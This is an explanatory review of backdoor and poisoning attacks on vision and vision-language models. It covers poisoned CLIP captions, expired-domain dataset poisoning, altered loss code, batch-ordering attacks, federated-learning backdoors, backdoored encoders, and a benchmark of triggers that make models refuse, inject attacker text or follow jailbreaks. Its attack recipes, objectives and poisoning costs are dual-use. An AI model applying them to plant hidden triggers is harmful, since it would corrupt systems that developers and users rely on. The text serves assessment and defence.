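Models like CLIP learn from pictures and captions that developers collect from the web. Usually nobody reviews the captions, so an attacker has less reason to keep them accurate. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to test backdoors in this kind of training.

Carlini and Terzis added a trigger to various images and paired them with captions that mention the target. Training brings the feature vectors of each pair closer together. CLIP could do this by changing the image vectors or the caption vectors, but only changing the image vectors puts a backdoor in the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, so that it was simpler for the model to change its representation of the trigger than that of every caption.

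They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about 3 million image-caption pairs. The trigger was a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the upper left corner of the image, covering about 0.5% of its area. They tried between 150 and 1,500 poisoned pairs and trained 32 models for each setting. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attack success rate was 50% when the model sorted images by class name. The number of poisoned pairs was

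$$0.0001 \times 3{,}000{,}000 = 300$$

The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on ordinary images. A backdoor that worked in this test did not always work when another classifier used CLIP's feature vectors, so a developer who uses CLIP as a pre-trained encoder can't assume that the 50% figure applies to her system.

Guo and colleagues report the same result in their survey of large vision models, with a 50% success rate at a 0.01% poisoning rate. But they list the training data as "Conceptual Captions or YFCC". Carlini and Terzis tested the backdoor on Conceptual Captions and used YFCC, a dataset of 15 million pairs, only for ordinary data poisoning. The survey's main text also omits the success rate and says only that altering 0.01% of the data can make CLIP misclassify images, which could suggest that the attack nearly always works.

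The survey also gives a much smaller figure of 0.0001%, or three pairs out of 3 million, with a success rate of 40%. This figure is for an attack that makes the model misclassify one particular image without a trigger, so it is a poor guide to how many examples a backdoor needs.

Huang and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate with the same 0.01% of pairs poisoned, also using a ResNet-50 and a patch. Many links in Conceptual Captions had stopped working by then, so they could download only 2.3 million pairs, of which they poisoned about 230. Their success rate was probably higher partly because they used standard captions such as "a photo of a banana", which closely match the class descriptions that CLIP uses to classify images. Carlini and Terzis used only captions already in the dataset.

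Huang and colleagues also tried a clean-label version, adding the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas. This attack used 0.07% of the pairs, or about 1,600, and succeeded 95.0% of the time on the ResNet-50. On the transformer it succeeded only 19.0% of the time, whereas adding the patch and changing the captions succeeded 99.8% of the time with 0.1% of the pairs poisoned.

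Carlini and Terzis also tested how varying the patch's position across the poisoned images affects the attack. They measured how much more similar CLIP's feature vectors were for two images with the patch than for two ordinary images. With 75 poisoned image-caption pairs, a patch in a fixed position raised the similarity by about 2.5 standard deviations, while a patch in random positions had almost no effect. Above about 300 pairs, random positions worked better, and the patch then worked wherever it appeared in a new image. An attacker who can alter only a few images therefore does better with a fixed position.

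### Can an attacker really alter public data?

All of these experiments begin with the attacker's examples already in the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an attacker could get them there. (Nicholas Carlini is the first author of both this study and the CLIP one.)

Many large image datasets are lists of links and captions, so each user has to download the pictures, sometimes years after the list was compiled. If the owner of a website lets its domain expire, someone else can buy it and put different pictures at the old links. Anyone who then downloads the dataset for training gets different images from the ones its compilers saw.

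At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied for no more than $60 a year. For $1,000, she could have controlled at least 0.08% of the images in Conceptual Captions, or about 2,600, well above the 300 that Carlini and Terzis needed. But she would not control the captions, so she would have to find enough links whose captions already mention her target.

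Carlini and colleagues bought some expired domains that had hosted dataset images and recorded requests for those images, without supplying any poisoned ones. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The study tested the effect on a model by replacing 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million links and captions, and training a CLIP model on the altered copy. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen image as explicit more than 90% of the time. Neither test used a trigger, so these were ordinary poisoning attacks. The study shows that an attacker could control enough images for a backdoor, but it doesn't test a backdoor planted this way.

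Carlini and colleagues also found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched only two datasets, Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, for websites that had changed both their owner and their pictures. They found one such website in Conceptual Captions, and its new owner was only showing an advertisement. They checked a few thousand websites in LAION-400M and found nothing that appeared malicious.

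"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also examines Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and which regularly publishes copies of all its articles. An attacker who times an edit well can get it into one of these copies before a volunteer removes it. Based on past edits, the paper estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower. The attack mostly threatens language models, but some image datasets also link to pictures in Wikipedia articles.

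A cryptographic hash can protect users from pictures that change after the publisher has listed them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets began to provide hashes of their images. But harmless changes such as resizing also change the hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who insisted on a match would lose two thirds of the dataset. Hashes also can't help if a picture was already malicious when the publisher computed its hash.

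Public data may even create a backdoor by accident. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake in Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption. They then searched two CLIP models, their own and one released by other developers, for a pattern that would act as a trigger. In both models they recovered a pattern related to the cake, with success rates of 92.4% and 98.9%. The search was designed to find a pattern that fools the model, so the high success rates alone don't prove that the cake pictures created a backdoor.

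### Does the share or the number of poisoned examples matter?

If an attack's success depends mostly on the share of training examples that are poisoned, larger datasets are harder to poison because the attacker has to alter more examples. If it depends mostly on the number of poisoned examples, adding clean data gives little protection. To find out which matters more, researchers have to vary the amount of clean data separately from the number of poisoned examples.

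Carlini and Terzis did this for CLIP in 2021. More recent experiments used language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an existing model, Qwen3-4B, to make hidden calls to software tools.

| Experiment | Amount of data | Enough poisoned examples | Too few |
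|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis: CLIP training | 50,000 to 3 million pairs | 300 at every size | 75 worked less well above 1 million pairs |
| Souly and colleagues: language-model training | 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text) | 250 documents at every size | 100 documents |
| *SilentCall*: language-model fine-tuning | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | Often about 1,000 | Fewer than 750 |

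In all three experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In *SilentCall*, models didn't learn the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. But the share can affect whether anyone notices the backdoor. When the *SilentCall* data had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models responded to at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

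These numbers don't carry over from one model to another. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested backdoors in language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that cause misclassification worked nearly every time on the smallest models but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. The same kind of backdoor worked well on the 70-billion-parameter model, so success does not fall steadily with size.

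Two recent experiments on vision models are less useful for this question because they changed the number and the share of poisoned samples together. *ToxicTextCLIP* found that 50 to 75 poisoned pairs among a million were enough for a text trigger to bring up the target in the first five results more than 80% of the time. When *BackdoorVLM* (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, image triggers that worked poorly at a poisoning rate of 1% all worked well at about 5%.

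Earlier mathematical guarantees for backdoor attacks were strongest when a large share of the examples was poisoned, or they required a large fixed number of poisoned examples. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that one poisoned example can be enough for some simple models. This result is far from showing that one picture could plant a backdoor in CLIP.

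The 2021 CLIP experiment is still the best evidence that, for vision models, the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their proportion. Its largest dataset had 3 million pairs, so it can't settle whether 300 poisoned pairs would be enough among 400 million. The weaker results with 75 pairs suggest that very large datasets might require more. Still, an attacker may not need to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is about 40,000 images.

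### What an assessor needs to know about the data

Someone judging whether an attacker could have poisoned a vision model's training data should find out:

- **Did the developer receive images or links?** For links, the assessor also needs the date when the publisher made the list and the date when the developer downloaded the pictures.
- **Did the download software check hashes of the images?** Some LAION datasets originally had hashes of only the link and caption, which don't reveal a changed picture. The assessor should also ask when the publisher computed the hashes and whether the developer kept pictures that failed the check.
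- **Who could change the pictures, and who could change the labels?** A contractor who only labels images can't add a sticker, but could mislabel every car with racing stripes.
- **How many examples came from each outside source?** The assessor needs the number as well as the percentage, since 0.01% is 300 examples in a dataset of 3 million but only 5 in a dataset of 50,000. Numbers for each class help too, because a clean-label attacker can use only the target class.
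- **Did the data come from a larger dataset?** LAION-Aesthetics, for example, takes almost all its images from LAION-2B-en, so a poisoned picture in the larger dataset could end up in the smaller one.
- **What did the developer remove before training?** Filtering may have removed some poisoned examples, but the assessor needs to know which method the developer used and how much data it removed.

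## Threats during training

An attacker who supplies data relies on someone else's training to implant the backdoor. A dishonest training service can measure clean accuracy and attack success rate itself, and keep training until both are high. An attacker who alters the user's training software, or who is one of many participants training a shared model, has less control than the training service.

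The evidence for all of these attacks comes from researchers who attacked their own models. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) said that there were no publicly known backdoor attacks on production models.

### The joint objective

Wu and colleagues describe the dishonest trainer with the same three conditions as before, now averaged over the training examples and weighted. Slightly simplified, she looks for

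$$\min_{x_\varepsilon,\, w_\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{N_0}\sum \lambda_C\, L(f_{w_\varepsilon}(x_0), y_0) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_\varepsilon}\sum \big[\, D(x_0, x_\varepsilon) + \lambda_I\, L(f_{w_\varepsilon}(x_\varepsilon), y_\varepsilon) \,\big]$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of ordinary images and $N_\varepsilon$ is the number with the trigger. Minimising the first sum keeps the model accurate on ordinary images. Minimising the second limits the visible change to each image and makes the model give triggered images the target label. The attacker sets the weights $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_I$ by how much she cares about each aim.

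A data supplier chooses only the altered images, $x_\varepsilon$, but a dishonest trainer also chooses the parameters, $w_\varepsilon$, as the symbols under "min" show.

### Fixing the trigger first or learning it with the model

The trainer can choose a trigger first and then train the model, as in BadNets, or learn the trigger and the model together. Wu and colleagues call these two-stage and one-stage training.

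*WaNet* (2021) fixes its trigger, a slight warp of the whole image, before training. A "warping field" determines how far each part of the image moves. The network then trains on ordinary images with their correct labels, warped images with the target label, and images with a different, partly random warp that keep their correct labels. Without this third group, the network tended to learn small pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the particular warp.

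The attack success rate was 98.8% to 99.9% on four datasets of digits, small photographs, traffic signs and faces. On images with a different warp, the networks' accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points lower than on unaltered images, so the networks had learned to distinguish one warp from another.

Abbasi and colleagues list WaNet under dataset poisoning, while Wu and colleagues list it under control of the training algorithm. Both classifications are defensible, since a data supplier can also add warped images to a dataset. In the CLIP experiments described earlier, a warp planted only through the data worked well with one image encoder and poorly with another.

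The attack in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) depends much more on controlling the training. The attacker trains the network that makes the triggers, called the generator, together with the classifier. For each training image, she picks one of three options at random:

- add the trigger made for that image, and train the classifier to give the target label
- add a trigger made for a different image, and train the classifier to give the correct label
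- leave the image alone, and train the classifier to give the correct label

The generator could still take a shortcut and produce the same trigger for everything. To discourage this, the attacker adds a "diversity loss" to the classification loss. For two images $x$ and $x'$, with triggers $g(x)$ and $g(x')$, it is

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert}{\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert}$$

This is large when two very different images get nearly the same trigger.

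Wu and colleagues say that under both WaNet and the input-aware attack, a model gives the correct label when random noise is added to a triggered image. That roughly fits WaNet, but under the input-aware attack, the model gives the correct label when an image carries another image's trigger. Someone testing for the input-aware attack by copying the trigger from one suspicious image onto others would therefore mostly get correct answers, and might wrongly conclude that the model has no backdoor.

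*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) presents one method that draws triggers at random from a preset distribution and another that trains a generator with the model to find the patterns that work best. Wu and colleagues expect that learning the trigger and the model together ties the trigger more tightly to the model's parameters. But WaNet's results show that an attacker can get a very high success rate without joint learning.

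### Changing the loss or the algorithm

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only the code that computes the loss, which guides what the network learns. The attacker can't change the user's dataset, watch the training or see the finished model. During training, the altered code adds a trigger to copies of the images, computes a second loss on those copies and balances it against the ordinary one. The user's stored images and labels don't change.

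They used this method to plant backdoors in models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, including one with a single-pixel trigger and one with a physical trigger. They also made a backdoor that switches the model to a different task, such as identifying the people in a picture instead of counting them.

Training a model in-house does not protect against altered code, and ordinary software tests may miss the change. The loss for the main task still falls as it should, according to *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), a short survey. A reviewer would have to read the loss code and notice that it does something extra.

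An attacker can also change the training algorithm. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that alternates between teaching the network a trigger and weakening its response to the trigger's simplest features. After several rounds, the network relies on subtler features. Since each round depends on what the network has learned so far, supplying a fixed set of images wouldn't have the same effect.

### Changing only the order of the data

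Networks usually learn from small batches of images, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The software normally picks the batches at random. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that an attacker who controls this choice can plant a backdoor using only genuine images with their correct labels.

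The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would produce. She then searches the real dataset for ordinary images that together produce nearly the same gradient, and feeds those to the network. These images don't contain the trigger, but they change the network's parameters in roughly the same way as the poisoned batch would.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, an image classifier, and two triggers. One was a flag-like pattern across the whole image, and the other was a set of nine white lines at the top. In some trials the attacker could see the model. In others she had to estimate the gradients with a substitute model of her own. These are the results with batches of 32 images:

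| Training | Clean accuracy | Triggered images given the target label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.6% | 10.9% |
| Altered images and labels | 73.3% | 99.7% |
| Chosen batches, flag, attacker sees the model | 78.5% | 91.0% |
| Chosen batches, flag, substitute model | 80.2% | 56.3% |
| Chosen batches, lines, attacker sees the model | 78.0% | 33.9% |
| Chosen batches, lines, substitute model | 80.8% | 17.6% |

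The last column includes images that already belong to the target class, so a model with no backdoor scores about 10%. With a substitute model, the white lines therefore did little better than no attack. The flag worked much better, but its results varied widely between target labels. Its best result with a substitute model was 68.1%, using batches of 128. The attack can work, but it is much less reliable than altering the images, and it works best when the trigger is large and the attacker can see the model.

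This attack matters more to a classification by stage than its success rates suggest. There is nothing wrong with the images or labels in the dataset, so inspecting every one of them would not reveal the attack. The harmful change happens when software or hardware passes the images to the training process. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the attacker's code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the program that samples the data. An assessor who treats "training data" as a single item would miss all of these places.

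The backdoor version of the attack can repeat some images and leave others out, as well as control the order of the batches, so a record of how often the training used each image might reveal it. Wu and colleagues say that the attack controls only the order, which is slightly too narrow.

### Backdoors in federated learning

In federated learning, the attacker controls only her own part of the training. Each round, the server averages the changes it receives from some or all of the participants, called clients. With $K$ equally weighted clients, the rule is

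$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(L_i - G_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the shared model's parameters in round $t$ and $L_i$ is client $i$'s version after training. With 100 clients, each update has a weight of 1/100, or 1%. Suppose a malicious client wants to raise one parameter by 0.5, and the others leave that parameter alone. An ordinary update from her would raise it by only 0.005.

An attacker can get around this dilution by sending an oversized update or by using several clients. She may also need the backdoor to last. Wu and colleagues group all these attacks under one heading, partial access to the training data, but separating them is still useful because a defense against one may not work against another.

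**Oversized updates.** A client can send an update so large that it still dominates after averaging. *XMAM* (2022) describes how a single client can use this to replace the shared model with the attacker's in one round. A server that can see individual updates could limit their size, but some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined result.

**Colluding clients.** Several clients can send updates of ordinary size that push the model the same way over many rounds. Limiting the size of updates does much less to stop this attack, which depends on how many clients the attacker controls. These clients may all be fake accounts belonging to one person. Wu and colleagues describe a distributed version in which each colluding client trains with a different piece of the trigger, and the complete trigger activates the backdoor in the shared model.

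**Persistence.** Honest clients keep training the model after the attack, and their updates can gradually erase the backdoor, possibly before anyone uses the model. Some attacks therefore concentrate on parameters that honest training changes little. A high success rate measured straight after the attack is weak evidence that the backdoor will last.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, tested backdoor attacks on federated learning using CIFAR-10. They divided its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 participants, and the server picked 10 participants at random in each round. Each update had a weight of 1%. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they had green paint, racing stripes or a striped wall behind them. These triggers were features already in the photographs.

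When one malicious participant sent an oversized update in a single round, the attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined. Accuracy on other images was unaffected. Poisoning that participant's data without enlarging the update failed to plant the backdoor. When the attack continued over many rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants did as well as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned their data.

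The experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. Only she had training images with the chosen feature, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that the model forgets the backdoor faster when honest participants have similar images. They also measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs for each trigger. The result shows that one participant can plant a backdoor, but it is weak evidence of how well the backdoor works on other cars.

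### How many clients could an attacker control?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) examined the shares of malicious clients that researchers usually assume. Earlier studies of attacks on general accuracy assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to control a quarter of its clients.

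They argue that a realistic attacker could control at most about 0.1% of clients if she only poisons their data, and 0.01% if she has to break into the devices to alter the updates directly. For Gboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones. Buying that many cheap devices, at their estimate of $25 each, would cost $2.5 million. An attacker who could break into that many phones could probably make more money by stealing passwords.

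An attacker with few clients also has to wait longer for the server to pick one. If the server picks 50 clients a round and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, it will pick a malicious one about once in 200 rounds. Some experiments skip this wait. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) notes that attack studies either fix the share of compromised clients or include a malicious client at regular intervals.

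Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even plain averaging held up fairly well when the share of malicious clients was realistic. On CIFAR-10, altered updates from 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9%. However, they studied attacks that try to lower general accuracy, which a backdoor doesn't need to do. Their limits on the number of malicious clients still apply to backdoors, but their accuracy figures don't show that averaging resists them. In a separate word-prediction test with about 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached a 50% backdoor success rate with just eight malicious participants (0.01%).

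Federations of banks or hospitals are different because they may have only a few dozen members, so a single member makes up several per cent of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues think attacks on these federations are unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That is a judgement about the members' behaviour, which an assessor can check for a particular federation.

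Later work on backdoors has mostly kept the assumption that the attacker controls a large share of the clients. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) allows up to 8 malicious clients out of 20. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) criticise unrealistic assumptions in earlier studies but still assume that the attacker controls 10% of clients. They also found programming errors that affect published results. Most attacks added the trigger after the image had been preprocessed, although a real attacker has to add it before. The code for one attack allowed impossible pixel values, and the attack was significantly less successful when they corrected this.

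Triggers have become more realistic. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to people in photographs. These sunglasses are closer to what a camera might record than a coloured square in a corner, though they are still an edit to an image file.

### What a buyer can learn from the delivered model

As with BadNets, a buyer can't rule out a backdoor by measuring only clean accuracy. In the batch-order experiment, two of the attacked models in the table were slightly more accurate than the model with no backdoor.

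She can learn more by testing a trigger she suspects. If adding yellow squares makes her model classify most of her stop signs as speed-limit signs, but doesn't have this effect on an independently trained model, she has good evidence of a backdoor. If the squares have no effect, she has ruled out only that trigger.

A buyer who finds a backdoor can't tell from the model's behaviour who planted it, because poisoned images, an altered loss and deliberately chosen batches can all produce the same wrong answer to the same trigger. To tell these attacks apart, she needs the training code, the exact dataset and a record of which images went into each batch. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from. But in *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that commercial training services often limit what customers can see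 or change. A buyer who wants these records should therefore ask for them before she signs the contract.

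## Threats from pre-trained models and fine-tuning

A developer who starts from someone else's model can end up with a backdoor in two ways. The downloaded model may already contain one, or a clean model may acquire one during fine-tuning, from altered examples or from a component that someone else trained. In the first case, the developer's own images may be clean, so inspecting them won't help. In the second, the developer can start again from a fresh copy of the original model, which is still clean.

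### Backdoored image encoders

Many developers build a classifier by training a small new network on top of a pre-trained encoder, whose parameters they leave unchanged. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed that an attacker who alters the encoder can control these classifiers without seeing the developers' images or interfering with their training. The attacker could be the encoder's publisher, or someone who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it.

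She needs a collection of unlabelled images and at least one ordinary picture of the target class, the "reference image". If she wants triggered images to come out as trucks, a photograph of a truck from the internet will do. She then trains a copy of the encoder to minimise the following, written here for one trigger and one reference image:

$$-\,\operatorname{avg}_x\, s\big(E'(T(x)),\, E'(r)\big)\;-\;\lambda_1\, s\big(E'(r),\, E(r)\big)\;-\;\lambda_2\,\operatorname{avg}_x\, s\big(E'(x),\, E(x)\big)$$

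$E$ is the clean encoder, $E'$ is the altered copy, $r$ is the reference image and $T(x)$ is an image with the trigger added. The function $s$ measures how similar two feature vectors are. The first term gives triggered images nearly the same features as the reference image. The second keeps the reference image's features close to their original values, and the third does the same for ordinary images. A classifier that labels the reference image a truck will then probably label any triggered image a truck too.

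Jia and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 and STL10, two collections of small photographs. They then built classifiers on top of the encoders for traffic signs, house numbers and whichever of the two collections they hadn't used to train the encoder. The trigger was a white square covering almost a tenth of the image. Attack success rates were 95.0% to 99.7%, and clean accuracy was mostly within one percentage point of a clean encoder's. On house numbers, clean accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points, perhaps because the extra training improved the features.

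These success rates include images that already belong to the target class, which matters most for the house numbers. The target digit was the most common one in that data, so classifiers built on a clean encoder gave the target label to 37.5% or 46.1% of triggered images. The equivalent figures for traffic signs were below 3%, so the success rates of 95.0% and 98.6% there are much better evidence of a backdoor.

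The attack depends heavily on the reference image. Three different pictures of trucks gave success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The two failures happened because the new classifier didn't recognise those pictures as trucks. Using all three pictures together raised the rate to 99.2%.

The attacker also has to guess what the encoder's users will build. Gao and colleagues noted that the older Trojaning attack loses control of the predicted class when the victim retrains the model for a new task. BadEncoder avoids this by taking its reference image from the new task. If a user builds something the attacker didn't foresee, triggered images will still have nearly identical features. The classifier may well put most of them in one class, but not necessarily one that is useful to the attacker.

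Jia and colleagues repeated the attack on two encoders in real use, one that Google had trained on ImageNet and OpenAI's CLIP. With new classifiers trained on top, the attack succeeded at least 98.9% of the time. When CLIP classified images by class name instead, the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time, but clean accuracy was only about 30% on traffic signs and 11% on house numbers, too low for anyone to deploy those two classifiers. The STL10 result is more informative, because the attack succeeded 99.96% of the time while clean accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 92.8%.

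### Vision-language models that inherit the backdoor

A vision-language model typically has a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network between them that converts image features into a form the language model can process. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 keep the vision encoder frozen, meaning that its parameters don't change during training. A backdoor in the encoder therefore carries over unchanged into the finished model.

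Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, used this to make a model describe things that aren't there. In their attack, BadVision, the attacker chooses a target image instead of a target class. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker first optimises the pattern so that the clean encoder already gives triggered images features somewhat like those of the target. She then retrains the encoder to bring the features closer to the target's, which takes smaller changes to its parameters than a fixed trigger would.

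When a photograph of a bus carried the trigger, LLaVA described a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa, in a museum. It then answered further questions about the false scene coherently. Another example used one edited image file of a driving scene, rather than a road test. The photograph showed traffic stopped at a red light, but the model described a car driving down a tree-lined road and advised the driver to carry on.

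Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful if the caption mentioned the main subject of the target image. Across five datasets, the success rate was 100% for LLaVA-1.5 and 98% to 99% for MiniGPT-4. With the altered encoder, LLaVA's score for captioning everyday photographs fell from 91.2 to 86.6 on ordinary images and to 1.6 when the trigger was present. The abstract reports an average relative error of 77.6% over eight benchmarks, but the scores in the paper's table give about 86%.

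The damage looks smaller on question answering partly because more than a third of the questions had two possible answers. Accuracy with the trigger was about 35% overall, but it was 54% on those questions, little better than guessing, and about 15% on open-ended ones.

Most of BadVision's effect comes from tampering with the encoder. A similar faint pattern, optimised against the unaltered encoder, succeeded at most 53% of the time on LLaVA and 3% on MiniGPT-4. Poisoning CLIP's pre-training data, the route described under data collection, barely moved the detailed features towards the target image. An attacker who wants this much control apparently has to alter the encoder directly.

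BadEncoder's success on one encoder also didn't reliably carry over to another. With its trigger budget reduced to match BadVision's, it succeeded at least 99% of the time on MiniGPT-4 but only about 2% of the time on LLaVA, where it also ruined the model's ordinary captions. Liu and Zhang suggest that LLaVA's encoder lacks the capacity to learn this backdoor and still work normally.

### Text encoders in image generators

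Image generators have a text encoder, which turns the user's description into vectors that guide image generation. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered only the text encoder.

The attack starts with two copies of the clean encoder and trains one of them. The trained copy learns to give ordinary descriptions the same vectors as the untouched copy, but to give descriptions containing the trigger the vectors that the untouched copy would give the attacker's own description. In one example, replacing the letter "o" with its Cyrillic lookalike changed the generated image from boats on a lake to the singer Rick Astley. Another version keeps most of the user's description and changes a single attribute, such as the style. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes and required only some English text,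 whereas poisoning CLIP's training data means retraining the whole model.

The attack still works only if the description contains the Cyrillic letter, which users are unlikely to type by accident. Struppek and colleagues point out that an attacker could offer a tool that claims to improve people's descriptions but also inserts the trigger.

This attack's success rate is hard to measure because generated pictures don't fall into a fixed list of classes. One measure compares the similarity of the encoder's vectors for two triggered descriptions with the similarity for two ordinary ones. A high score means that the trigger gives the generator similar vectors for very different descriptions, but it doesn't by itself show that the resulting picture matches what the attacker wanted.

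People who build image generators usually add the text encoder without fine-tuning it, so an attacker who backdoors the encoder doesn't have to make the backdoor survive further training.

### Backdoors acquired during fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune vision-language models on examples that each contain an image, a question or instruction, and the desired answer. An attacker who supplies some of these examples can put a trigger in the image or the text and write any answer. An attacker who runs the fine-tuning can also change the loss and choose which parts of the model to train.

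Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *TrojVLM*, studied an attacker who runs the fine-tuning and has all the data. They mainly attacked BLIP-2, in which a component called the Q-Former connects the image encoder to the language model. They trained only the Q-Former, using a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with a 20-by-20-pixel patch on the image and a fixed piece of text, such as a web address, inserted in the answer. When an image has the patch, the backdoored model is meant to describe it correctly but include the fixed text in the description.

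Ordinary training on these examples sometimes made the model repeat the inserted text or write nonsense, such as "eating a spoon". Lyu and colleagues therefore added a second loss that rewards the model for choosing words close in meaning to the correct ones. They judged the quality of the captions after deleting the inserted text. This is a sensible way to test whether the model still understands the picture, but users would see the full caption, including the inserted web address.

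Even if a developer checks that her image encoder and language model match the publishers' originals, this attack can leave a backdoor in the small component that joins them.

Lyu's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes VLOOD, a follow-up to TrojVLM that uses data from outside the original training distribution. According to the dissertation's abstract, both attacks work without direct access to the original data. But the TrojVLM paper assumes full access, so only VLOOD is evidence about an attacker who lacks it.

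An attacker who only supplies examples also risks using images that don't resemble the ones the finished model will see. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (2024) tested how this mismatch affects older attacks on vision-language models. When the two sets of images were of the same kind, all the visual attacks succeeded more than 76% of the time at a poisoning rate of 10%, and minor differences between the sets had little effect. But a 10% rate is demanding, since the attacker would have to supply 2,000 of the examples in a fine-tuning set of 20,000.

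### Text triggers and image triggers compared

Studies of vision-language models use such different assumptions that their success rates are hard to compare. *BackdoorVLM*, posted in November 2025, ran the same tests on 12 attack methods, using two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and three datasets. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned about 1% of the fine-tuning examples and the vision encoder stayed frozen.

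The benchmark covers five kinds of harm. The table gives attack success rates for three text triggers, a small patch on the image, and a second picture blended faintly across the whole image. Where two figures appear, the first is for LLaVA-1.5 and the second for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Harm | What the triggered model does | Text triggers, both models | Small patch | Blended picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
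| Targeted refusal | Refuses to answer | 99.9–100% | 0.0%, 5.2% | 97.3%, 64.3% |
| Malicious injection | Answers, then adds the attacker's text | 99.6–100% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 93.5%, 29.9% |
| Jailbreak | Follows harmful instructions | 99.7–100% | 32.3%, 37.2% | 95.4%, 69.0% |
| Concept substitution | Mistakes one thing for another | 18.2–77.5% | 17.1%, 19.9% | 70.2%, 36.3% |
| Perceptual hijack | Describes the attacker's picture instead | 97.6–99.7% | 0.6%, 3.0% | 93.8%, 72.2% |

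Text triggers worked almost every time except on concept substitution, the harm closest to what a backdoor does in an ordinary classifier. Image triggers had much more varied success. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the blended picture's advantage over the patch to size, since a trigger that covers the whole image is easier for the model to learn.

In the jailbreak tests, LLaVA-1.5 followed 32.3% of the harmful instructions with the patch, which is no improvement for the attacker because the original model followed 35.6% before any fine-tuning. The patch had some effect on Qwen2.5-VL, which originally followed 7.5% and, after poisoning, followed 15.4% without the patch and 37.2% with it.

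One of the image attacks, Shadowcast, failed completely at concept substitution. It was designed for swaps between similar things, but the benchmark tested swaps between unrelated categories. Liu and Zhang found a similar pattern: Shadowcast succeeded 3.4% of the time on assorted photographs but 86% when they restricted it to pictures of golden retrievers.

Some attacks are designed to make a model respond to a pair of triggers, one in the image and one in the text. The models mostly learned to respond to the text trigger and not the image trigger. For targeted refusal on LLaVA-1.5, the text trigger alone worked 100% of the time in three such attacks, and the image trigger alone never worked. The image trigger contributed more to concept substitution. In one attack on LLaVA-1.5, the success rate was 47.7% with the text trigger, 8.3% with the image trigger and 62.5% with both.

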